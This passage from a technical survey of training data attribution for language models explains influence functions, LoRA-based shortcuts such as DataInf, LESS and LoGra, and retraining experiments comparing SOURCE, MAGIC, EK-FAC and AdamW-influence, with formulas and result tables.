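The number of steps $F$ takes to approach $1/\sigma$ depends on the curvature $\sigma$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $F$ comes within 1% of $1/\sigma$ after about 46 steps for a curvature of 1, but only after about 4,600 steps for a curvature of 0.01. Influence functions can therefore be accurate in some directions and far off in others at the same point in training.

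Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a small dataset on concrete strength. The correlation between unrolling and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect on the outputs. This is some evidence that the omitted component is harmless, but only for a tiny network trained for a long time. The theorem also requires that the learning rate decline in a particular way over an unlimited number of steps and that batches be drawn independently. A language model trained on most of its corpus only once meets neither condition.

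Another theorem applies when training produces models from a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form as the density in the Bayesian method. As the randomness shrinks to zero, influence functions become the best first-order way to turn a sample of models trained with an example into a sample trained without it. This result requires the final models to be concentrated at the lowest possible loss, which is a stronger condition than reaching a local minimum.

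### What a downloader of final weights lacks

None of these methods can score the original corpus without the training examples. Someone who has only a language model's final weights can compute the gradient of a query but has no training examples to compare it with. They could score other texts, but those scores would estimate the effect of adding the texts to the training data. The table lists what else each method needs.

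| Method | Training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | A sample to estimate the curvature, and every document to score | None |
| Bayesian influence functions | A supply of batches for the sampler, and every document to score | None |
| Multi-stage EK-FAC | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Weights from before fine-tuning |
| SOURCE | Data from the stage to score and from all later stages | Several checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps; for Adam, the scaling of each parameter |
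| MAGIC and sketched metadifferentiation | Every batch, in the original order | Initial state, random seeds, exact training code and the means to rerun training |
| Gunn's sketches | Every batch, in the original order | As for MAGIC, with enough computing power and storage for many runs |
| Distributional attribution | The full training set | Models from several seeds; with unrolling, the training runs themselves |

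Even with a fully open model, SOURCE requires that the developer saved and published intermediate checkpoints. Applying MAGIC to pretraining is impractical for a small group even with a perfect record of the run, because one query would take several times as much compute as pretraining the model.

Attribution is much easier for fine-tuning, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has the starting weights, the data and the batch order for that stage, and can save as many checkpoints as storage allows. Except for multi-stage EK-FAC, which traces pretraining data, all of these methods can then attribute the model's behaviour to the fine-tuning examples, even if the pretraining corpus is secret.

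## Cheaper calculations for LoRA fine-tuning

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and others introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves a layer's original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which together form an adapter:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times N_i$ matrix, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, $B$ is an $N_o \times r$ matrix, and $s$ is a constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. (This $A$ is unrelated to the EK-FAC factor $A$.)

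With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. An influence function needs derivatives only for the weights that training can change, so the layer's gradient is also 256 times smaller, and its block of the Hessian is 256² (about 65,000) times smaller.

If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, the chain rule gives

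$$\nabla_B L = s\,G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = s\,B^\top G.$$

The adapter's gradient is the full gradient compressed by the adapter's own matrices, so it depends on how far fine-tuning has gone. LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$, so the gradient of $A$ is zero until $B$ changes.

LoRA attribution requires a smaller calculation but gives no information about pretraining. If a fine-tuned model answers a question in French, LoRA attribution can estimate which fine-tuning examples made that answer more likely, but it can't identify the pretraining data from which the model learned French.

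### DataInf

Even with LoRA, each layer's curvature matrix can have billions of entries. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids building or inverting this matrix.

They first replace the layer's Hessian with an average of outer products, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$ for that layer. The two matrices agree on average if the labels come from the model's own predictions. Real training labels do not, so this is already an approximation. DataInf then swaps the order of two operations and averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

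$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Each matrix on the right is a multiple of the identity plus a single outer product. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a matrix directly:

$$\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

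This matrix multiplies every direction at right angles to $g_i$ by $1/\lambda$ and the direction of $g_i$ itself by the smaller number $1/(\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2)$. With $v$ for the query gradient, the layer's contribution to the influence of example $k$ becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(v^\top g_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(v^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

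The first term is the plain gradient product. The second subtracts part of what the example has in common with the rest of the training data. The expression contains only products of two vectors, so no large matrix appears.

For $L$ layers with $D$ trainable parameters each, DataInf's computation grows as $nDL$ and its memory as $D$. Direct inversion takes computation proportional to $nD^2L + D^3L$ and memory proportional to $D^2$. Kwon and colleagues list LiSSA as slower than DataInf by a factor of $D$, but they note in a footnote that the computation for a faster version of LiSSA grows at the same rate as DataInf's. They used the faster version in their experiments. DataInf's remaining advantage over it is that DataInf needs no iterations.

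#### When the error is small

The inverse of an average generally differs from the average of the inverses. For example, in a layer with three parameters, four training examples might have the gradients $e_1$, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ (unit vectors along the three axes). The average of their outer products has 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Adding damping of 0.1 to each diagonal entry and inverting gives 1.67, 2.86 and 2.86.

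DataInf instead averages four inverses. Along the first axis, two of them are $1/1.1 = 0.91$ and two are $1/0.1 = 10$, for an average of 5.45. Along each of the other axes, one is 0.91 and three are 10, for an average of 7.73.

| Direction | Exact inverse | DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 1.67 | 5.45 |
| $e_2$ | 2.86 | 7.73 |
| $e_3$ | 2.86 | 7.73 |
| Ratio of first to second | 0.58 | 0.71 |

A ranking within one layer depends on the ratio, not the overall size. DataInf discounts the common direction $e_1$ less than it should.

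Kwon and colleagues prove that the error in the inverse grows at most in proportion to $D^2$ if the gradient entries and the damping stay within fixed limits. They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA, where $D$ is small. In their proof, the error also depends on how much the individual outer products differ from their average, which more training data need not reduce. The bound contains a factor of $1/\lambda^3$, so more damping lowers it.

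The distortion can be much larger in more than three dimensions. Kwon and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry. Suppose a layer has 1,000 parameters and 1,001 training gradients of length 1, two along the first axis and one along each of the others. The damping is then 0.0001. The exact inverse weights the first axis 0.52 times as much as each of the others, while DataInf weights it 0.999 times as much.

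Within a large layer, DataInf may thus differ little from the plain gradient product, except along directions that a large fraction of the training gradients share. But it also rescales each layer by $1/\lambda$, which is larger for layers with small gradients. A plain product would almost ignore those layers, so the rescaling could account for some of DataInf's advantage in experiments.

#### The original tests

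Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on four text classification datasets in which they had flipped 20% of the labels. They compared each method's scores with those from the exact damped inverse. On one dataset, at rank 1, the correlation was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for plain gradient products and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf also found the flipped labels about as well as the exact method.

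DataInf took 13 seconds to score 4,500 examples on another dataset, LiSSA took 70 seconds, and the exact method took more than three hours. Three hours is surprisingly long, because each of RoBERTa-large's 24 adapters has only 8,192 parameters at rank 4, and a GPU can invert 24 matrices of that size in minutes at most. The exact method probably ran on unoptimised code, so the reported thousandfold speedup is weak evidence of how fast an optimised exact calculation would be.

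DataInf's main test on a large language model used Llama-2-13B-chat, fine-tuned at rank 8 on tasks with ten classes of 90 training examples each. For each test example, the paper calculates what percentage of the 90 highest-scoring training examples belong to the same class. On arithmetic problems with written reasoning, DataInf averaged 99.6% and plain gradient products averaged 25.8%. On sentence transformations, such as reversing the order of the words, both averaged above 98%. The fine-tuned model solved only 31% of the arithmetic problems and 35% of the sentence transformations. The test did not include retraining without the highest-scoring examples, so it shows that DataInf finds related examples but not that they caused the model's answers.

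### LESS

LESS omits the Hessian altogether. Its purpose is to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, derive its score from a single training step. If ordinary gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the loss on a query $z'$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell(z')^\top \nabla \ell(z).$$

Adding this up over training gives TracIn. LESS makes two changes. The first is that it replaces $\nabla\ell(z)$ with $\Gamma(z)$, the step that the Adam optimizer would take. Under Adam, parameters with small gradients move almost as far as the others. The second is that LESS uses the cosine between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths. Long answers tend to have short gradients because the method averages over their tokens, and a plain product would therefore favour examples with short answers. The score is

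$$\sum_{i} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$ through the data and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass.

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each one.
2. At every checkpoint, compute each candidate example's Adam step for the LoRA weights.
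3. Multiply it by a random matrix to compress it to 8,192 numbers, and store the result.
4. Compress the gradients of a few examples of the target skill in the same way, and average them for each subtask.
5. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and train on the top 5%.

Xia and colleagues computed gradients for about 270,000 instruction examples, which took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. The compressed gradients filled 17.7 gigabytes. After that, choosing data for a new skill took less than a minute.

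They tested the selected data by training on it. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). BM25 selects examples by the words they share with the target, and the representation method selects them by how similar the model's internal states are on the two.

| Benchmark | Random 5% | BM25, 5% | Representations, 5% | LESS, 5% | All data |
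|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

In all three comparisons, LESS did better than the other methods of choosing 5% of the data. It beat training on all the data in one of the three, and in five of nine when Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B are included.

The short first round of fine-tuning was essential. Using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B instead lowered the average score from 49.3 to 46.2, almost the same as for random selection. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when using DataInf and TracIn to choose worked examples for prompts. Scores from a small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the candidates were more useful than scores from the much larger pretrained Llama-2-13B-chat.

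LESS is better suited to choosing data than to explaining a model. Xia and colleagues state that their score does not support conclusions about what would have happened if an example had been left out of training. The score also counts two identical examples as twice as helpful as one. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients worked about as well for Mistral-7B as data chosen with Mistral's own. Reusing gradients this way saves computation, but the result suggests that the scores mostly reflect general properties of the examples rather than what a particular model learned from them.

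### LoGra

Unlike the other two methods, LoGra works on models trained without LoRA, including pretrained ones. Choe and colleagues borrow only LoRA's shape. They insert three small layers next to each linear layer: an encoder $P_i$ that compresses the input, a bottleneck, and a decoder that expands the result again. The bottleneck's weights are all zero, so the model's output stays the same. Its gradient is nevertheless

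$$P_o\, G\, P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o g_t)(P_i a_t)^\top,$$

where $P_o$ is the transpose of the decoder, and $a_t$ and $g_t$ are again the layer's input and output gradient at token $t$. The result is a compressed copy of $G$. LoRA's adapters compress $G$ in a similar way, but training determines their matrices, whereas LoGra chooses $P_i$ and $P_o$ beforehand and never trains them.

Compressing the two sides separately also keeps the projection matrices small. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 numbers per compressed gradient, Choe and colleagues estimate that these matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. An ordinary projection matrix would take up 128 terabytes.

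With $P$ for the combined projection, the influence is

$$(P g_{\text{query}})^\top \big(P H P^\top\big)^{-1} (P g_{\text{train}}).$$

The matrix in the middle is small enough to compute without the independence assumption of EK-FAC.

Choe and colleagues justify discarding most of the gradient by pointing to damping. They assume that the average squared gradient in each direction is about equal to the curvature $\sigma$, so gradients are small where the loss is flat. A direction's contribution to the damped influence is then proportional to $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, this ratio is 0.91 for a curvature of 1 but only 0.09 for a curvature of 0.01. Since damping already shrinks the contribution of flat directions, a projection that keeps only the high-curvature ones should lose little.

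The argument about steep directions supports choosing $P_i$ and $P_o$ from the main directions of a K-FAC estimate. In the tests, this worked better than random matrices for two small image classifiers but not for GPT-2, perhaps because the K-FAC estimate was too crude for a transformer. Choe and colleagues therefore used random matrices, which the argument does not cover, for their large language models.

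Choe and colleagues used up to 1,800 retraining runs in their tests on the image classifiers and GPT-2. They measured LDS and removed the highest-scoring examples to see how much the output changed after retraining. LoGra came slightly behind EK-FAC and clearly ahead of plain gradient products and representation similarity. On the larger models they could only inspect the results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-2 XL, the top texts usually resembled the query in subject or style, but for Pythia-1.4B they often seemed unrelated. These rankings used normalised scores because the ordinary influence formula kept returning outliers with very large gradients.

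### How the methods compare

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated two of the DataInf tasks with LoRA on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and got very different results. The table gives the share of top-ranked training examples that belong to the query's class.

| Task and model | Plain gradient product | DataInf | Representation similarity |
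|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations, Llama-2-13B (Kwon and colleagues) | 98.5% | 99.7% | – |
| Sentence transformations, Llama-2-7B (Li and colleagues) | 12.6% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Sentence transformations, Mistral-7B (Li and colleagues) | 28.2% | 21.1% | 98.8% |
| Arithmetic with reasoning, Llama-2-13B (Kwon and colleagues) | 25.8% | 99.6% | – |
| Arithmetic with reasoning, Llama-2-7B (Li and colleagues) | 85.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
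| Arithmetic with reasoning, Mistral-7B (Li and colleagues) | 74.9% | 68.0% | 100% |

With plain gradients, the task that was easy in one study was the hard one in the other. Differences in the models, the fine-tuning or the way each team ranked the scores could explain this. DataInf's clear lead in its original test did not carry over to a similar test.

Representation similarity did very well at matching examples by class in Li and colleagues' tests, but in the LESS experiments it chose worse training data than random selection did. Examples of the same class naturally have similar representations, but that does not make them the most useful ones to train on. Li and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against using DataInf to sort examples by class, but much weaker evidence about whether it predicts the effects of training.

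*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is more directly useful for choosing between shortcuts because it compares DataInf, LESS, EK-FAC and plain gradient comparisons on the same tasks. No method was best on every task, and in some applications methods that use no attribution did as well or better. EK-FAC treats curvature more carefully, but this did not give it a consistent lead over methods that need less computation.

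EK-FAC relies on a particular structure in the gradients. LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$ each act as an ordinary linear layer, so their gradients have this structure, although Kwon and colleagues had doubted that EK-FAC would work for LoRA because of this requirement. An approximation may be unnecessary for small adapters. Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC, the exact method, on LoRA adapters for a model with 7 billion parameters.

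Compression matters more for full models, and keeping more of each gradient can improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this with AdamW-influence, which follows an example's effect through the optimizer's updates. Randomly sampling 8,192 gradient entries per layer instead of 512 improved agreement with retraining on all three of their models, but the calculation took two to three times as long. *LoRIF* (2026) saves space by storing each compressed gradient as a product of thin matrices. For example, storing a 64 by 64 table in full takes 4,096 numbers, but storing it as the product of one column and one row takes only 128. The saved space allows a larger projection, which on GPT-2 gave more accurate attribution than LoGra with the same storage. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) also beat LoGra on LDS at every subset size it tried, using text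 representations learned specifically for attribution. The paper's comparison is less informative for LESS, because it used only one of the four checkpoints that LESS normally combines. In the original LESS experiments, using a single checkpoint cut the average gain over random selection from 3.3 points to 1.8.

#### Does the curvature correction change the ranking?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared attribution scores directly, without a downstream task. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on five datasets each, and scored 1,000 documents per model-dataset pair. The methods included plain gradients, Adam-adjusted gradients as in LESS, and gradients corrected with an inverse Hessian.

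The rank correlation between the Hessian-based scores and the gradient similarities was negligible. But when Schoenegger and Roth trained a simple classifier to predict from one method's scores which of two documents the other would rank higher, its accuracy was generally above 75% for methods of the same family. They conclude that one method might replace another despite the low correlation.

A less encouraging explanation is that the methods agree on some queries and give roughly opposite rankings on others. Each query has its own classifier, which can learn that a higher score from one method means a *lower* score from the other. If two methods put three quarters of all pairs in the same order, Kendall's rank correlation would be 0.5, so an average near zero suggests that agreement on some queries is offset by reversed rankings on others. Someone using the cheaper score would not know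 which case applied.

Errors in the estimated inverse Hessian could be one cause of such reversals. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate gradient-based rankings. To avoid the instability of that estimate, it leaves out the Hessian and uses the cosine similarity of LoRA gradients as the training target. The encoder can therefore only be as good as those cosine scores.

#### The effect of rank

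Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of LoRA rank most directly. The correlation between DataInf's scores and those computed with the exact inverse generally fell as they raised the rank from 1 to 2 and 4, which is consistent with their error bound. They had no exact scores for rank 8 because computing them would have taken more than 18 hours for a single dataset. DataInf still detected flipped labels better than the plain gradient product and LiSSA at all four ranks.

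These ranks are low compared with the 128 that LESS uses, where DataInf's approximation could be considerably worse. Quirke and colleagues recommend lowering the rank to save computation, but do not measure how this affects accuracy. A higher rank also gives fine-tuning more freedom, so it changes the fine-tuned model as well as the approximation. Measuring agreement with an exact inverse cannot separate these effects, or show whether the scores at any rank predict the result of fine-tuning again without the examples.

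## Retraining experiments that test the predictions

The direct way to check attribution scores is to retrain a model on altered data and see whether its output changes as predicted. In such tests on GPT-2, a small language model, correlations between predicted and actual changes have ranged from below 0.2 to 0.98. Differences between attribution methods account for part of this range, and the tests also differ in the kind of change they measure.

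### Three different changes to predict

Suppose a researcher removes a group of documents and retrains. With one random seed, the loss on a query rises by 0.03, and with another it falls by 0.01. The correct prediction depends on the target:

- **The average over training runs.** The answer is a rise of 0.01, if these two seeds are typical. SOURCE aims at this target, and testing it requires several retrained models for every altered dataset.
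- **One specific run.** The initial weights and the order of the batches stay fixed, so the answer for the first model is a rise of 0.03. This is MAGIC's target.
- **Removal from a single training step.** Training runs as before up to some step, omits the example from that one update, and continues with the original batches. If the model sees the example in three passes through the data, the other two exposures remain.

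Ilyas and Engstrom separate the first two targets by splitting the error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The average is over random seeds. In the example, a prediction of exactly 0.01 has no error of the first kind, but its mean squared error is still 0.0004 because the two runs differ. Fixing the randomness makes the second term zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call the single-run target harder because anyone who could predict every run could also calculate the average, but knowing the average isn't enough to predict each run.

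When the seed varies between training runs, training noise lowers the measured correlation, even for a perfect predictor of the average result. Vary and colleagues derive corrections for this. Without a correction, the correlation can come close to 1 only if the experimenters fix the seed or average over many runs.

### SOURCE and the average over runs

The tests in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* covered regression, image and text classification, and language modelling. The models ranged from a network with 560,000 parameters for handwritten digits to GPT-2 with 120 million. For each task and subset size, the researchers drew 100 random subsets of the training data and trained 5 to 100 models on each, for a total of 500 to 10,000.

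SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and representation similarity when the scores came from a single trained model. Averaging scores over ten training runs considerably improved SOURCE, TRAK and EK-FAC, which suggests that much of what a single run's scores capture is specific to that run. With averaging, SOURCE led on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse when the test removed only one example at a time, but this is weak evidence against the scores because results vary randomly between runs.

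SOURCE's advantage was clearest in the situations for which Bae and his co-authors designed it. In one test, they trained networks for only three passes on data with deliberately wrong labels or target values. EK-FAC did worse than TracIn in this test, although it had done better when training was nearly complete. In another, they trained a network on one dataset and then on a second, and predicted the effect of removing data from the first. SOURCE with one model usually predicted more accurately than the other methods with ten. For EK-FAC and TRAK, they had to pool the two datasets.

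They also took 100 test items that the models classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring training examples for each instead of random ones, retrained, and counted how many items the new models got wrong. SOURCE was better than the other methods at finding examples whose removal caused these errors, including on CIFAR-10. This test is closer to how people use attribution, because they usually read only the top of a ranking.

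### MAGIC and one specific run

Ilyas and Engstrom trained an image classifier, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, then retrained it many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the images. The losses predicted by their method, MAGIC, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on nearly 300,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 questions from the MMLU benchmark. MAGIC's rank correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

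MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. TRAK and EK-FAC gave values of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph. LDS does not measure whether a method predicts the right size.

Because MAGIC extrapolates linearly, its accuracy declined as researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%. The near-perfect figures therefore apply to small random deletions, not to removing, say, half of a dataset.

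### Four methods on the same fine-tuning task

Quirke and colleagues used Bergson to compare MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText with nearly the same settings Ilyas and Engstrom used, scored the training data for 50 test passages, and compared the predictions with the results from 400 retrained models.

| Method | Rank correlation (LDS) | Pearson correlation | Computation for the scores |
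|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 | Three to five times as much as training, for each query |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 | Curvature factors and training gradients at every checkpoint; about six times EK-FAC with six checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 | One set of curvature factors and one gradient per training example |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 | One gradient per training example, compressed and stored for later queries |

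MAGIC's near-perfect Pearson correlation means that, in this experiment, the effect of removing a subset was almost exactly the sum of the individual influences that MAGIC calculates. For random subsets of a fixed size, the sums of two methods' scores correlate as strongly as the individual scores do. EK-FAC's correlation of 0.295 is therefore roughly the correlation between its individual scores and the exact influences. This means EK-FAC accounts for only about 9% of the variation in those influences (0.295 squared), compared with about 19% for SOURCE and 4% for TrackStar.

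Several approximations contribute to this loss. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final weights. SOURCE follows the course of training, but it divides it into a few segments, averages over batch orders, and relies on EK-FAC for the curvature. TrackStar compresses the gradient of each weight matrix to 1,024 numbers, which Quirke and colleagues consider consistent with its low score. It also rescales the gradients to a common length, which can help find relevant documents but discards information about how much each document changes the loss.

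The choice of target also favours MAGIC, because the retrained models apparently share the original run's randomness. This probably explains only part of the gap, because EK-FAC also scores well below 1 in tests that average over seeds, a target that suits it better.

For the 50 passages, MAGIC needed as much computation as 150 to 250 fine-tuning runs, less than the 400 runs needed to check the predictions. Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to exact unrolling that they have enough compute to run.

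They also tested MAGIC on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of biosecurity texts. They scored individual tokens for their effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The top tokens therefore mattered as a group, but this result doesn't show whether MAGIC ranked them correctly within the group. The experiment didn't include any other attribution method.

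### Matching the formula to the optimizer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated where errors arise when unrolling is approximated because the exact computation is too slow. They looked at the effect of removing an example from a single training step. For each setup, they chose 50 or 200 training examples at random, retrained with each one separately left out of that step, and compared the change in loss with the prediction.

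They distinguish three kinds of error:

- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one. The batches, the order of the data and the learning rates are easy to match by replaying the training log, but the optimizer is not.
- **Algorithmic errors** come from approximations in the calculation, such as replacing a curve with its tangent.
- **System errors** come from rounding and from GPU operations that give slightly different results each time. They affect retraining too, and they were small.

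The largest configuration error was that existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW. SGD uses each gradient once and discards it. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and moves each parameter by roughly $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a typical setting, $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and takes 10% from the new gradient. Removing a gradient of 1 from one batch lowers $m$ by 0.1 at that step, by 0.09 at the next, by 0.081 after that, and so on. Only about 65% of the total effect occurs within the first ten steps, whereas the SGD formula assigns all of it to the first. The removal also changes $v$, and therefore the size of later steps, by an amount that depends on the other examples in the batch.

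Deng and colleagues correct for this with a method called AdamW-influence. It slightly reduces a training example's contribution to the batch gradient and tracks the resulting changes in the weights, $m$ and $v$ together through all later steps. Like the fast version of SGD-influence that they use as a baseline, it scores every training example in one backward pass over the recorded run. Tracking three quantities instead of one triples the computation and working memory.

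The calculation is still too large to run on all the parameters of a language model. The usual random projections would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately, so Deng and colleagues instead use a random subset of the parameters and ignore the rest. For the language models, they repeat this with ten subsets and average the scores.

The table gives the rank correlations with retraining for models trained with AdamW.

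| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
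| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row. The gains for GPT-2 are the most useful because they turn a weak ranking into a fairly good one. The largest relative gain was for the convolutional network at the high learning rate, but it raised the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be of much use.

Deng and colleagues also trained the small networks with SGD, and the result reversed. For the multilayer perceptron at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. The improvement therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from the new formula being better in general.

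#### Learning rates and the length of training

Accuracy fell sharply at high learning rates. For the multilayer perceptron, the correlation for AdamW-influence dropped from 0.948 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 0.043 at 0.01. Larger steps take the altered run too far from the original for the linear approximation to hold.

The errors also build up over later steps. For examples near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. The GPT-2 results show the same pattern across runs of different lengths. With text blocks of 256 tokens and a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of blocks lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96, and the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

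To flag unreliable scores without retraining, Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of the error. At step $t$, the new error in parameter $i$ grows roughly as

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\dot\theta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\dot\theta_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right),$$

where $\dot\theta_t$ is the predicted shift in the weights and $H_t$ the Hessian for the batch. The second term comes from AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$. Adding up these errors over the run gave a ranking of the examples that correlated with their true errors at 0.83 to 0.89 on the small image networks.

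Deng and colleagues blame the linear approximation for most of the error that remains after correcting for the optimizer. MAGIC's results cast some doubt on this. MAGIC is also linear, yet it predicted the results of retraining GPT-2 almost perfectly at a peak learning rate of 0.0008, eight times the highest that Deng and colleagues used for that model. Their remaining error also includes the effects of approximating the Hessian crudely with products of gradients and of ignoring most of the parameters. These may matter more than the linear approximation. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the MAGIC experiments used a version of Adam modified to make training smoother and removed random subsets from the whole run.

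#### Choosing data during training

Deng and colleagues used AdamW-influence to choose training data in two ways. Offline selection scores all examples after a complete training run and trains a new model on the best ones. Online selection scores the candidates for each batch during training by estimating how much each candidate would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error.

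The best $K$ for the multilayer perceptron was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, which is consistent with the error analysis. The next table shows the perplexity of Llama 3.2-1B on a multilingual question-answering test after training on half of the candidates from the Tulu 3 instruction data. Lower perplexity is better.

| Selection method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
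| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 1.955 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 1.810 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.868 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.764 |

When Deng and colleagues kept 80% of the candidates instead of half, the offline and online versions of AdamW-influence came within 0.02 of each other. In practice, online selection should match the optimizer and look only a few steps ahead, or further when the learning rate is low. They expect offline selection to remain competitive in short runs or at low learning rates. The comparisons did not include random selection, so the results rank the methods but don't show how much any of them improves on it.

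### Whether a better Hessian helps

Influence functions rely on so many other approximations that a more accurate Hessian might not improve their predictions. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether it does on networks small enough to compute the Hessian in full. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and for each setup retrained about 5,000 times, using 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each.

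More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored highest or nearly tied for highest, followed by the Gauss–Newton Hessian, then a version of it that ignores links between layers, then EK-FAC, and then K-FAC, which lacks EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence.

Each step in this sequence is an approximation that reduces computation. For a network with eight hidden layers, the table shows how much each step contributed to the total error in the curvature and to the total drop in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC.

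| Approximation added | Curvature error, 10 passes | LDS loss, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | LDS loss, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton in place of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| No links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's factors within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

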